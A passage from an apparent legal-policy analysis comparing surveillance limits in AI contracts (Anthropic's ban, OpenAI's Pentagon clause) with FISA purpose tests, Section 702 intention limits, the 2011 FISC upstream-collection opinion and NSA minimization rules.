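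In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The Pentagon had argued that the company might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation, but the court accepted unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has deployed it. The same evidence shows that the surveillance ban did little to constrain anyone in practice. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see what military users asked Claude to do.

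On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon, allowing it to continue removing Claude from its systems. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing tasks the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

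On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

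The two courts also differ about what prompted the designation. The appeals court said in an April order, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), that it was Anthropic's refusal to authorize mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare by contract. Lin concluded that the government had not shown that the refusal alone would have led to the penalties. The restrictions had been in place for two years while the government praised the product and granted the company a security clearance. If a refusal alone can justify such a label, few suppliers will insist on limits stricter than the law.

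The lawsuits concern penalties, so they are unlikely to settle what "mass surveillance" means. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to accept the ban, since the California court stressed that the department is free to choose its AI supplier.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced the designation, and published extracts from it the next day. The first version, as OpenAI quotes it, permitted "all lawful purposes" and addressed surveillance in two sentences. One required any handling of private information in intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other authorities, including military directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The other prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information, "as consistent with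 these authorities".

The sentence on monitoring does not mention intent, but it forbids little because it covers only "unconstrained" monitoring. Nearly all government monitoring is subject to some constraint, if only a supervisor's approval or a deadline for deletion. An agency could also dispute whether location records that a broker offers for sale are "private information". In case B, it could argue that it had monitored nothing private and had followed its own procedures anyway.

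The amendment of 2 March added two more sentences. The first bans intentional use for domestic surveillance. The second begins "For the avoidance of doubt" and records the department's understanding that the limit prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of U.S. persons, including through the purchase or use of commercially acquired personal information.

The reference to purchased data is the most valuable part of the amendment, because it prohibits something that the law generally allows. An analyst would breach it by asking the system to reconstruct a particular American's movements from phone records that the department bought legally. Because the sentence covers the "use" of data as well as its procurement, it also makes it harder to rely on the narrow official definition of surveillance, which counts only collection.

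The ban is probably best read as applying even to surveillance that the listed laws allow, though its opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", leave some doubt. A government lawyer could read them as limiting the ban to surveillance that those laws already forbid. But the reference to purchased data would then add almost nothing, and courts generally avoid readings that leave part of a contract without effect.

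Purchased data loses this protection when an agency wants it for some other reason, as in case B, where nobody deliberately tracks Americans.

In case A, "deliberate" may cover slightly more than "intentionally". An analyst who opens a profile, sees that the subject is American and asks the system to find out more is deliberately monitoring an American, whatever the ultimate aim. Neither word easily covers the original forty profiles, because the analyst asked for the broker's contacts, not for Americans. Deleting "intentionally" would not entirely solve the problem, because the clause would still bar using the system "for" domestic surveillance, and a lawyer could argue that "for" refers to the user's aim.

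Anthropic's ban did not mention intent, but it applied only to mass surveillance. OpenAI's clause applies to the surveillance of even one American, but only if it is intentional. Unlike Anthropic's ban, it therefore covers the lawyer in case C, if someone can prove the pretext. Anthropic's ban is stronger against a large by-product such as the one in case B.

OpenAI also reports an assurance from the department that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement. This limits who may use the system, and an auditor could check it against a list of accounts. It would exclude the DIA, which holds bulk phone-location data. It presumably would not exclude US Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer app's data, because that is a military command rather than an intelligence agency. The CIA and the FBI are not part of the department, so the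 assurance does not cover them. OpenAI gives the assurance in its own words, and the contract language it quotes does not include it.

### The arguments over "intentionally"

Critics such as EFF and Laperruque argue that the clause leaves open the most common route to Americans' data, because incidental surveillance does not count as intentional. OpenAI's summary of the amendment makes this gap easy to miss because it omits the word "intentionally". According to the summary, the language makes explicit that the company's tools "will not be used to conduct domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". That wording seems to rule out all such surveillance, although the clause covers only what users try to do.

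The amount of data agencies hold makes the gap more serious. The *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Preliminary Relief* (2026), filed on Anthropic's side by the civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT, describes how broadly the Pentagon and other agencies collect data and the dangers of applying AI tools to it. If an agency already holds records on millions of people for legitimate reasons, an AI system can reveal a great deal about Americans before anyone intends to learn about them.

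OpenAI replies that the wording is only one layer of protection. The company provides the system only through the cloud, keeps control of the safety software, involves staff with security clearances, and could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms. It considers this arrangement better than Anthropic's original contract. The California court's finding that Anthropic could neither see nor block misuse somewhat supports that view.

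But safeguards need a rule to enforce. If OpenAI's software flagged the work in case B and the department answered that it was studying a port, the clause would give the company no clear ground to object. NSPM-11 may also have weakened this defense. Agencies must now ensure that suppliers cannot prevent the use of systems the military depends on, and software that can block a request arguably gives a supplier that power.

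OpenAI also says that the contract refers to surveillance laws as they exist today, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. The extracts only partly support this. They give a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons but name FISA and Executive Order 12333 without dates. If a president relaxed the order, the department could argue that the contract refers to the new version. The rest of the contract may resolve the question.

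The amendment is still a clear improvement on the language it supplemented. The ban on "unconstrained monitoring" prohibited almost nothing. Under the new sentences, deliberately tracking an American with purchased data is a breach, and the department can no longer describe it as just another lawful purpose. The critics are right that the clause does not cover by-products, but they are comparing it with a rule the Pentagon might never have signed.

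The Pentagon's supporters would say this argument gives the contract too much importance. AFPI, a think tank that filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington case, argues that officials accountable to the public should set the terms of war, and that a supplier cannot expect "a private veto over lawful operations". Section 2(d) of NSPM-11 likewise makes commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping AI use lawful.

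This argument has some force. Companies are a poor substitute for Congress, and if each supplier wrote its own limits, an analyst could face different rules depending on which model was available. But the argument assumes that the law is an adequate limit. Anthropic complained that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with data that agencies hold legally, and making officials responsible for obeying the law does not address that complaint.

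The table sorts the main provisions by form.

| Provision | Key words | Form | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 list, item on tracking (rescinded) | "intent or purpose"; "solely" | Purpose | By-products, and tracking for mixed reasons |
| 2024 high-impact category (rescinded) | Output is a "principal basis" for a risky decision or action | Effect as the trigger, procedural in its demands | Profiles that influence no decision |
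| NSPM-11, section 2(d) | "unauthorized or unlawful" | That of whichever existing rule applies | Lawful by-products and purchases |
| Pentagon's standard contract term | "any lawful use" | None of its own | Everything the law allows |
| Anthropic's surveillance ban | "mass surveillance" | Conduct or effect, depending on how one counts | Anything below an undefined scale |
| OpenAI's first version | "unconstrained monitoring" | Conduct, tied to existing law | Monitoring under almost any constraint |
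| OpenAI's amendment | "intentionally"; "deliberate" | Purpose, with some arguable reach into knowledge | By-products, including those of bulk purchases |
| OpenAI's exclusion of military intelligence agencies | No use without a new agreement | Conduct | Other military users |

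## Purpose tests at the point of collection

The AI restrictions of 2024 to 2026 take much of their content from surveillance law, including its reliance on purpose. American judges have examined the purpose of intelligence surveillance since the 1970s. For some years the government applied the resulting test so strictly that prosecutors could barely advise intelligence agents, but since 2001 the test has been easy to pass. Neither version limited how many bystanders' conversations the government could collect. A 2011 court opinion on domestic messages that the NSA collected without seeking them provides the clearest evidence of what such tests miss.

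### The primary-purpose test

Between 1976 and early 1978, David Truong, a Vietnamese citizen living in the United States, sent copies of secret American diplomatic cables to Vietnamese officials in Paris. He used a courier who, without his knowledge, worked for the CIA and the FBI. To find out who was supplying the cables, the FBI tapped Truong's phone for 268 days and bugged his apartment for about 255. The Attorney General approved the surveillance, but the government did not seek court approval. The source turned out to be Ronald Humphrey, an employee of the US Information Agency. A jury convicted both men of espionage, and they appealed, arguing that the FBI had needed a warrant.

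The surveillance in *United States v. Humphrey* (Eastern District of Virginia, 1978) began before Congress passed FISA, so the main limit on it was the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The trial judge ruled that the government could do without a warrant only while its investigation was "primarily" about foreign intelligence. The judge treated a change of purpose as a question of fact, to be settled on the evidence at a hearing. The evidence included memoranda between the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies on 19 and 20 July 1977 showing that officials had begun to assemble a prosecution. The judge excluded everything the FBI had recorded after 20 July and admitted the earlier recordings.

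The appeals court agreed in *United States v. Truong Dinh Hung* (1980), in an opinion by Judge Winter. The defendants wanted a stricter test, under which the government could skip the warrant only if foreign intelligence was its sole purpose. Winter rejected this because almost every foreign intelligence investigation is partly a criminal one, so the government would nearly always fail the test. He also rejected the government's argument that it could skip the warrant if it sought foreign intelligence to any degree.

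*Truong* shows how a court can establish what officials were trying to do. The judge had a paper trail, and defense lawyers could challenge the government's account of it. But the case also shows how much a legitimate purpose can permit. For seventy days before 20 July, agents intercepted all of Truong's calls. Winter considered this reasonable because the FBI was looking for an unknown source, and any caller might have been that person.

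### The barrier between investigators

FISA originally required a senior official to certify that "the purpose" of the surveillance was to obtain foreign intelligence. Several appeals courts took this to mean the primary purpose, following *Truong*, although that case had not involved the statute. The Justice Department worried that judges would infer a criminal purpose whenever prosecutors seemed to be in charge. In 1995 the Attorney General adopted procedures to prevent "either the fact or the appearance" of prosecutors directing or controlling an intelligence investigation.

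The department's lawyers came to apply these procedures very strictly. Under a barrier that people called "the wall", prosecutors could not give the FBI's intelligence agents any meaningful advice once the department was considering prosecuting a target.

A rule about purpose had in effect become a conduct rule about who could talk to whom, perhaps predictably, since supervisors can observe meetings more easily than they can judge motives. The barrier had the reasonable aim of stopping the government from using FISA to avoid the requirements for a criminal wiretap. But it did not reduce the number of people whose calls the FBI recorded, and it made cooperation difficult even when everyone involved wanted to stop the same spy.

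After the September 11 attacks, the government asked Congress to change "the purpose" in FISA to "a purpose", but in October 2001 Congress chose "a significant purpose". The FISC nevertheless reimposed much of the barrier in 2002. It barred law enforcement officials from making recommendations about starting or expanding FISA surveillance, and it required the FBI and prosecutors to invite lawyers from another Justice Department office to their meetings. The government's appeal was the first ever made to the Court of Review, which sits above the FISC.

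The government won *In re Sealed Case* (2002), in which the judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review concluded that the 1978 statute had never required a primary purpose. They reasoned that prosecuting a spy is one way of stopping espionage, so an official who plans a prosecution may still be pursuing foreign intelligence in the statute's sense. They called the line drawn in *Truong* "inherently unstable, unrealistic, and confusing". They also cited congressional testimony that requirements based on that line may have contributed to the FBI's missing opportunities to anticipate the September 11 attacks.

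The judges then explained that the government meets the "significant purpose" test as long as it has "a realistic option" of dealing with the target other than by prosecution, such as recruiting the person or watching them for longer. When surveillance starts, the government usually has not decided whether to prosecute, so it nearly always has such an option. The judges acknowledged that the remaining limit might make little practical difference.

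The judges also ruled that a court should look at the purpose stated by the senior official who certifies the application, not at what the investigators who started the case may have wanted. If the court doubts that the government has any purpose other than prosecution, it can demand a further explanation from that official. An application should still fail if its only aim is to gather evidence of past crimes to punish someone, or if the government is using FISA to investigate an ordinary crime unconnected with any foreign threat.

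This relaxation was easier to defend for the surveillance the Court of Review was considering than for later surveillance under Section 702. FISA's original procedure also requires probable cause about the target, whatever the official's purpose. Section 702 keeps the phrase "a significant purpose" but drops the probable cause requirement, so it relies more on the purpose test to limit collection, even though that test has become easier to pass.

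### Section 702's four limits on intention

Section 702 also lists things that an agency may not do "intentionally". The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report from the independent federal agency that reviews such programs, reproduces four of them. An agency may not intentionally:

1. target anyone it knows at the time to be in the United States;
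2. target someone it reasonably believes to be abroad, if the purpose is to target "a particular, known person" it reasonably believes to be in the United States;
3. target a U.S. person it reasonably believes to be abroad;
4. acquire a message when it knows at the time that the sender and all intended recipients are in the United States.

The first three limits concern the choice of target, and the word "target" already implies an aim. The House committee that worked on FISA in 1978 described a target as the person about whom or from whom the government seeks information. Deleting "intentionally" from these limits would change little, because an agency can hardly target someone by accident unless it mistakes who or where they are. Only the fourth limit concerns what the agency receives, and it applies only to messages with no sender or recipient abroad.

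Ordinary incidental collection satisfies all four, no matter how many messages it picks up. For example, the foreign businessman who buys missile parts might email a freight agent in Houston. The agency has targeted the businessman, who is neither an American nor in the United States. It wants to learn about his purchases, not to reach the freight agent. Their emails have one end abroad, so the ban on domestic messages does not apply.

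### Proving reverse targeting

The second limit is the ban on reverse targeting, a kind of pretext Congress had worried about since the 1978 act. According to the House report on that act, the certification of purpose was meant to stop the government from targeting a foreign power when its "true purpose" was to learn about an individual for reasons unrelated to foreign intelligence.

Someone investigating reverse targeting has to infer the purpose from records, as the judge did in *Truong*. In case C, where an analyst targets a lawyer's foreign client to read the lawyer's mail, the written explanation for the targeting would mention only the client. An investigator could compare it with what the analyst did afterwards. It would be suspicious if the analyst opened only the emails to and from the lawyer, wrote reports only about the lawyer, or dropped the client as soon as the two stopped corresponding.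 None of this would be conclusive, since the lawyer might really have been the client's most informative contact.

The wording makes reverse targeting harder to prove. Lawful collection requires only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose", while reverse targeting requires that reaching the American be "the purpose". An analyst who is interested in both the client and the lawyer can argue that the first condition is met and the second is not. A court might read "the purpose" as the main purpose, as several appeals courts once did with the same words in the 1978 act. That reading would catch an analyst who cared mostly about the lawyer, but it would also bring back the task of ranking motives, which the Court of Review thought unworkable.

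The American must also be a particular person whom the agency already knows of. If an agency chose foreign accounts because they corresponded with many Americans, hoping to find somebody of interest, it would have no particular American in mind, so the second limit would probably not apply. It would still have to justify each foreign target under a separate requirement.

Judges who review Section 702 surveillance also start from a presumption in the government's favor. In 2011 the FISC accepted the NSA's statement about why it had collected certain messages, citing a 1926 Supreme Court decision under which courts presume that officials have done their duty unless there is clear evidence otherwise. The defendants in *Truong* could dispute the government's account in court, but an American whose messages an agency has collected through a foreign target usually does not know about it and so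 cannot object.

### How the NSA collected domestic messages

According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of 3 October 2011, written by Judge John Bates, the NSA was collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702. It got about 91% of them directly from internet companies and the rest through "upstream" collection, which intercepted traffic as it traveled across the internet.

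The upstream devices searched passing traffic for a "selector", such as a target's email address. They captured messages to or from the target, as well as messages between other people that mentioned the address, known as "about" communications. The devices could not pick out single messages, so they took whole "transactions", the sets of data packets that a computer reassembles into something readable. One transaction can contain many messages. If a webmail service sent a page of emails to someone's browser as a single transaction, and one email mentioned a target's address, the NSA would acquire the entire page.

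The government first told the court about these bundles on 2 May 2011, although the NSA had been collecting them since before the court first approved Section 702 surveillance in 2008. Bates noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection program. The court had believed that upstream collection would pick up purely domestic messages only in rare, theoretical cases.

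To estimate how many bundles contained domestic messages, NSA staff reviewed by hand a random sample of 50,440 of the roughly 13.25 million transactions the agency had acquired upstream in the first half of 2011. About 90% contained a single message, and the other 5,081 were bundles. Ten of the bundles, or about one in 500, contained at least one message whose sender and recipients were all in the United States. The agency had collected between 1.29 and 1.39 million bundles in those six months, so this rate implies about 2,600 with a domestic message. The NSA gave a range of 996 to 4,965, presumably to allow for sampling error, and the court converted this to roughly 2,000 to 10,000 a year.

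The reviewers had not checked the single messages. But the NSA would also collect an email from one person in Ohio to another if it mentioned a target's address and traveled through a foreign server or a monitored international link. When the court asked about these emails, the NSA replied that domestic messages should be no more common among single messages than among bundles. With no count to use, the court relied on this assumption. It applied the rate for bundles to nearly 12 million single-message transactions and concluded that the agency might be acquiring as many as 46,000 domestic messages of this kind each year.

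The NSA also acquired messages that had at least one American party and no connection with a target, only because they were bundled with something relevant. The court estimated their number based on whose account each bundle came from. It was less concerned about the 300,000 to 400,000 bundles a year from targets' own accounts, since the messages in those were presumably all to or from the target.

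| What the NSA acquired upstream | Found in the sample of 5,081 bundles | Court's estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bundles with at least one wholly domestic message | 10 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| Single domestic messages mentioning a target's address | Not examined | Up to 46,000 |
| Bundles from the account of a non-target in the United States | 17, including the 10 above | 7,000 to 8,000 |
| Bundles from the account of a non-target abroad | 2,668 | At least 1.3 million |
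| Bundles whose user the NSA could not identify or locate | 224 | 97,000 to 140,000 |

Most messages in the bundles from non-targets abroad were probably between foreigners. But the court calculated that if even one in a hundred of these bundles included one message involving an American or someone in the United States, they would add more than 10,000 such messages a year. It concluded that the NSA was probably acquiring tens of thousands of wholly domestic messages annually, and tens of thousands of other protected messages from people with little or no relationship to a target.

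These figures strongly support the claim that intelligence work regularly produces forbidden results that no one intended. Such results can also go unnoticed. Until the NSA reviewed the sample, the government maintained that the agency had never found a wholly domestic message in its upstream data.

### Intentional, but not known

The fourth limit forbids intentionally acquiring a message that the agency knows to be domestic, and the NSA's procedures had to be reasonably designed to prevent this. The government argued that it did not acquire the domestic messages intentionally, because it did not want them and had installed technical filters to keep them out. It said that some got through because the filters had failed.

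Bates rejected this argument. The devices were working as configured, capturing any transaction that contained a selector. After the sample, the government knew that this process would bring in tens of thousands of domestic messages a year. Bates cited a definition from American tort law, under which a person intends a result if they act to produce it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. The government also suggested that an acquisition became unintentional once an analyst discovered that the message was domestic. Bates replied that the statute concerns intention at the time of acquisition.

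The NSA's targeting procedures still passed because the statute refers to "any communication" whose sender and recipients are "known at the time of acquisition" to be in the United States. Bates read this as requiring a separate inquiry into each acquisition. When the devices captured a bundle, they could not identify where the parties to each message were. So although the NSA knew it was collecting some domestic messages, it did not know at the time that any particular message was domestic.

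Bates was uncomfortable with this conclusion, writing that the NSA had "circumvented the spirit" of the limits. But he applied the wording because it was clear and did not lead to an absurd result.

The *Model Penal Code*'s rule on deliberate ignorance would have made little difference, because it requires awareness of a high probability, and the chance that a given bundle contained a domestic message was only about one in five hundred. The NSA could be certain only that the program as a whole would collect domestic messages, but the statute applied to each message separately. A device that could identify the parties immediately would have given the agency the knowledge that made the collection illegal, although it would also have allowed the agency to filter those messages out.

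On Bates's reading, an agency acts intentionally when it is practically certain of the result, so a ban on "intentional" conduct does not always permit by-products. If a court read OpenAI's clause in the same way, the analyst in case A who knew that the contact map would profile Americans might well be in breach. This gives some support to OpenAI's side of the argument. But Bates was interpreting a surveillance statute, and the Supreme Court had taken a narrower view of discriminatory purpose in *Feeney*. OpenAI's amendment also uses the word "deliberate", which suggests the narrower meaning.

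### The same facts under other tests

The court had two more tests to apply, and neither depended on whether the NSA knew what was in a particular bundle.

FISA's minimization requirement covers what an agency acquires, keeps and shares about U.S. persons. Bates found that the acquisition part of the NSA's procedures met this requirement because he accepted that the NSA had no feasible way to collect only the relevant portion of a bundle. The sharing part also met it. The government had promised not to use any message that was to or from an American and had no connection with a target, except to protect against an immediate threat to life.

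The procedures failed because of what they let the NSA keep. An analyst who opened a bundle had to check only the message they wanted to use. If they recognized a wholly domestic message, the agency would delete the entire bundle. Otherwise the bundle would go back into the database for at least five years, with no warning to the next analyst that it contained Americans' unrelated messages. Bates thought this approach tended "to maximize the retention" of irrelevant information. He suggested alternatives, including specially trained reviewers, labels on the bundles and earlier deletion, and found that the government had not shown why it could not adopt them.

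The Fourth Amendment test required the court to weigh the government's need against the intrusion. The program's purpose still helped the NSA here, because collection aimed at foreign intelligence does not require a warrant and the occasional domestic message did not change the program's overall purpose. But the search also had to be reasonable, and on this point the government made two arguments about the by-products.

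The government first said that the protected messages were a small share of the roughly 26.5 million transactions it acquired upstream each year. Bates agreed, but held that the absolute number also mattered, and that tens of thousands a year was "a very large number". He reasoned the opposite way from the majority in *Feeney*, which thought that the number of women affected could not turn a permissible purpose into a forbidden one.

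The government then said that it had acquired the messages incidentally. Bates accepted that description but ruled against the government anyway, because collection can be incidental to a lawful aim and still be unreasonable. The Court of Review had held in 2008 that incidental collection did not make lawful surveillance unlawful, but Bates pointed out that its decision concerned people who had been in direct contact with a target. In this case, the NSA had acquired people's messages only because they were bundled with a relevant one.

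The court found that the collection complied with the statute's targeting rules but not with its minimization requirement or the Constitution. Compliance with the targeting rules depended on what the NSA knew about each message, while compliance with the other two depended on how many messages it was collecting, how private they were and what happened to them afterwards.

The Fourth Amendment ruling depended on purpose as well as effect. The largest group of wholly domestic messages, the single emails that mentioned a target's address, troubled the court much less than the unrelated messages in the bundles. Bates thought the single emails were reasonably likely to contain foreign intelligence, so acquiring them served the program's purpose, and he counted mainly the results that did not serve it. Under a rule that only capped the number of domestic messages, the single emails would have been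 the bigger problem because there were more of them.

The court gave the government thirty days to correct the procedures or stop collecting the affected bundles. The government submitted new rules that restricted access to the bundles most likely to contain domestic messages. The court approved the rules, so the NSA could continue to collect bundles.

In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that only mention a target, and Congress has since expressly prohibited the practice, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The prohibition is closer to a conduct rule, because it identifies a kind of collection that the agency must not set out to do. Ending this collection removed the source of the 46,000 messages in the court's upper estimate, which the older ban on acquiring known domestic messages had not done.

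### What the targeting limits do prevent

The targeting limits look better when judged against the abuse Congress originally had in mind. In the 1970s, investigators discovered that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans for political reasons, and FISA was a response. The oversight board concluded unanimously in 2014 that Section 702 would be "a relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent" or to monitor political activists. The board reasoned that the program does not allow comprehensive monitoring of any U.S. person and forbids deliberately acquiring even one message known to be entirely domestic.

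The first reason is a good one because an official who wanted to follow an American activist would get only the activist's communications with foreign targets, and would have to invent a foreign intelligence reason for each target. Inventing these reasons would be slow and would leave a written record. To target the activist directly, the government would need an individual court order under another part of FISA. According to the government's own reviews, the agencies also follow the targeting rules in nearly every case.

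The second reason is weaker, because the 2011 opinion shows how much collection a ban on deliberately acquiring known domestic messages can still allow. The board's statement is still accurate, and the gap may not matter much for political repression, because someone pursuing an activist needs that person's messages rather than a random selection of strangers' emails. But the activist's protection also depends on having few contacts abroad. A campaigner who corresponds with dozens of foreign officials and organizations could have many messages in the government's data without having been targeted.

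The courts have mostly sided with the government on ordinary incidental collection. The federal appeals courts for the Second, Ninth and Tenth Circuits have each held that such collection under Section 702 requires no warrant and is reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. These rulings do not conflict with the 2011 opinion, which concerned people who had not been in contact with a target. They mean that in case A, where the agency collected the arms broker's email lawfully, the forty Americans would probably have no constitutional objection to the collection itself.

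The board's staff quote a 2019 decision in which the Second Circuit reasoned that monitoring what terrorists abroad tell people in the United States is at least as important as monitoring what they tell each other. This is a sensible argument for allowing the collection, since a message to an accomplice in Chicago may be the one that reveals an attack. But it also means that the American end of the conversation is part of what makes the program valuable, even when the government has no particular American in mind. That makes it harder to describe the collection of Americans' messages as "incidental".

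## Minimization: limits on what is kept and shared

In case A, an analyst asks an AI system to map an arms broker's contacts. The agency collected the broker's email lawfully, so the targeting rules give the forty Americans in it no further protection. Their protection depends instead on minimization, the rules on what an agency may keep and share about U.S. persons. These rules can restrict results that limits on intention allow. In 2011, for example, the FISC found that the NSA's collection of domestic messages complied with the targeting limits, but the court rejected the agency's rules for keeping them. How much minimization protects Americans in an ordinary year depends on several qualifications in the statute and on whether the agencies' computers delete what they should.

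### The statutory definition

FISA defines minimization procedures in 50 U.S.C. 1801(h). The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), which renewed three of the Section 702 certifications on 18 March 2025, quotes the parts of that definition relevant to the program. Agencies need "specific procedures" that are "reasonably designed" to minimize the acquisition and retention of nonpublic information about U.S. persons who have not consented, and to prohibit its dissemination. These requirements apply only as far as the government's need for foreign intelligence allows.

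This definition applies regardless of why the agency collected the information. It covers a Houston freight agent's email whether the agency wanted it, expected it or got it by mistake, and it covers information about an American whom two foreigners discuss. In that sense the definition is based on effects. But "reasonably designed" procedures can still fail fairly often, and the more useful a kind of collection is, the more information about Americans the need for intelligence can justify keeping.

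A Supreme Court case on criminal wiretaps, *Scott v. United States* (1978), shows that ignoring agents' motives does not always help the people under surveillance. Federal agents investigating a drug ring had to minimize their interception of irrelevant calls. They recorded all 384 calls completed over thirty days, although by their own account only 40% concerned narcotics. The Court upheld the surveillance because it found the agents' conduct objectively reasonable in the circumstances, even though they had made no real effort to minimize. Under that test, their intent did not matter.

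Two further parts of FISA's definition deal with sharing. An agency may not share information that is not foreign intelligence in a way that identifies a U.S. person, unless the identity is necessary to understand foreign intelligence or assess its importance. Despite the definition's other limits, agencies may keep and share evidence of a crime for law enforcement purposes. If the freight agent's email contains evidence of a tax fraud unrelated to missiles, the agency can pass it to prosecutors, even if it would otherwise have to discard it.

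The strictest part of the definition applies only to channels used exclusively by foreign powers, which the Attorney General can put under surveillance without a court order. If an American communicates on such a channel, the agency may not disclose the contents, use them for any purpose or keep them for more than 72 hours (originally 24). The exceptions are a court order and a threat of death or serious injury. This comes close to an effect rule. It also restricts "use", which includes having an AI system compile profiles from stored email. The general part of the definition lists only acquisition, retention and dissemination.

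The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court considers expected results when it reviews the procedures. It refused the drug-trafficking certification because its rules did not state the stricter standard for Americans' information, but a month later it approved rules with the same omission for three other certifications. The drug certification allowed the NSA to target minor figures in the trade with no link to a foreign power, and the court thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many of their messages would contain no foreign intelligence. Targets under the other three had to have some connection with subjects such as foreign governments or terrorist groups, so the court expected fewer irrelevant messages from Americans. The court was relying on a prediction, since nobody counts these messages.

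### One email from Houston

Suppose the freight agent emails the businessman who buys missile parts, quoting a price for shipping valves and apologizing for a late reply because a parent is in the hospital. The NSA obtains the email from the businessman's provider. *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) governs how the agency handles it. The government released that document with redactions in May 2025. The version the court approved in March 2025 made only a few changes, mainly to the rules on lawyers' mail and the vetting of foreign travelers.

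The email goes into a restricted database, labeled as raw data. Analysts must destroy an American's information at the "earliest practicable point" at which they can identify it as "clearly not relevant" to the purpose of the collection. That duty has little effect on an email nobody opens, which stays in the database until five years after the certification expires. The NSA can therefore keep an email for almost six years if it arrived at the start of a one-year certification.

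| What the NSA holds | How long it may keep it |
|---|---|
| Email that nobody has evaluated | Five years after the certification expires |
| An American's information that is clearly irrelevant | Until someone recognizes it as such |
| Email with foreign intelligence that the NSA could report with the American's name | No fixed limit |
| Encrypted email | As long as the code-breaking takes, then five years |
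| Wholly domestic email | Until someone recognizes it, unless the director makes a written exception |
| Email that only mentions a target | Until someone recognizes it |

The periods can be longer if a lawsuit requires the government to preserve evidence. A senior official can also extend the five years for a whole category of messages, but the court must be told. The director can apply the exception for domestic email only message by message, and only if the agency had properly targeted one of the parties and the message contains, for instance, significant foreign intelligence or a threat to life.

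The price for the valves in the freight agent's email probably qualifies as foreign intelligence, so the NSA can keep the email. That decision applies to the whole email, so the sentence about the hospital presumably stays too.

If the analyst writes a report, the NSA normally has to mask the American's name, perhaps as "a U.S. freight company". It can include the name only for recipients who need it for their official duties, and only on one of ten grounds. Some of these are broad. One, for example, is that the information indicates the American "may be the target of intelligence activities" by a foreign power. In the freight agent's case, a customs official trying to stop the shipment would need to know which company to call, and the identity would probably count as necessary to understand the intelligence.

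Recipients of a masked report can ask for the name later, a step known as unmasking. The NSA released the identities of more than 16,000 U.S. persons to other agencies in 2018, nearly twice as many as the year before (Kingston and Ferran, 2019). Officials may need many names for a legitimate reason, such as warning a thousand American companies hacked by a foreign government, so the increase does not show that they had become careless. It does show that masking is a default officials can reverse, which means it limits who learns an identity but not how many identities are released.

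Masking applies to reports, not to raw data. The NSA can give raw data, such as an unedited email, to the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center, each of which follows its own procedures. The FBI receives raw data only for predicated national security investigations, which accounted for about 3% of Section 702 targets in 2025, according to the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The NSA may also give raw data to foreign governments for help with translation or technical analysis, on condition that they use it for nothing else.

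The NSA's rules on lawyer-client messages would help in case C, where an analyst targets a foreign client in order to read an American lawyer's mail. Anyone at the agency who recognizes such a message must destroy it if it contains neither foreign intelligence nor evidence of a crime. Otherwise, they must take it to the agency's general counsel. These rules apply whatever the analyst's motive, so nobody has to prove the pretext, but they depend on that same analyst to recognize and report the message.

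Applied honestly, these rules would also remove many of the forty profiles in case A. An arms broker's mailbox includes correspondence with relatives and perhaps a dentist, and an agency is unlikely to need a profile of the dentist to protect the United States from weapons proliferation. Yet the rules would not stop the system from writing that profile or the analyst from reading it, and the same analyst decides whether to keep it. Minimization therefore limits the spread of by-products far more than their creation.

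### When deletion fails

Deletion rules work only if the software carries them out. In November 2020, a coding error in an update to an FBI system stopped the automatic deletion of emails and chats without attachments. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the FBI improperly retained 72,391,011 items. Some were collected under Section 702 and others under individual FISA orders.

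Keeping these items violated the retention rule even though nobody had meant to keep them, and the court made the FBI account for it. There would have been little to report under a rule based on purpose. FBI staff had opened 130,514 of the items, about one in 550, after their deletion date, and 193 disseminations had included information from them. By December 2024 the bureau had deleted all but 380, which it was holding for lawsuits or until it could recall the reports that used them.

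The episode supports both sides of the argument about by-products. A fixed deadline gave overseers something to measure, and they eventually got the data removed, but the rule did not prevent the result. The small share of items that staff opened is less reassuring than it looks, because a person has to choose which old emails to read, while an AI system with access to the database could have gone through all 72 million.

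More recent evidence is harder to obtain. In a letter to colleagues on 3 June, Senator Wyden (2026) wrote that a still-secret FISC opinion of 17 March described "serious abuses of Section 702" affecting Americans' rights. He did not specify whether the abuses involved keeping data, sharing it or something else.

### The end of "about" collection

After the 2011 opinion, the NSA continued its "about" collection, which gathered messages that merely mention a target's address, under new safeguards. One barred analysts from searching upstream data with an American's identifier. The aim was to let the by-products stay in the database but keep analysts from looking for Americans among them.

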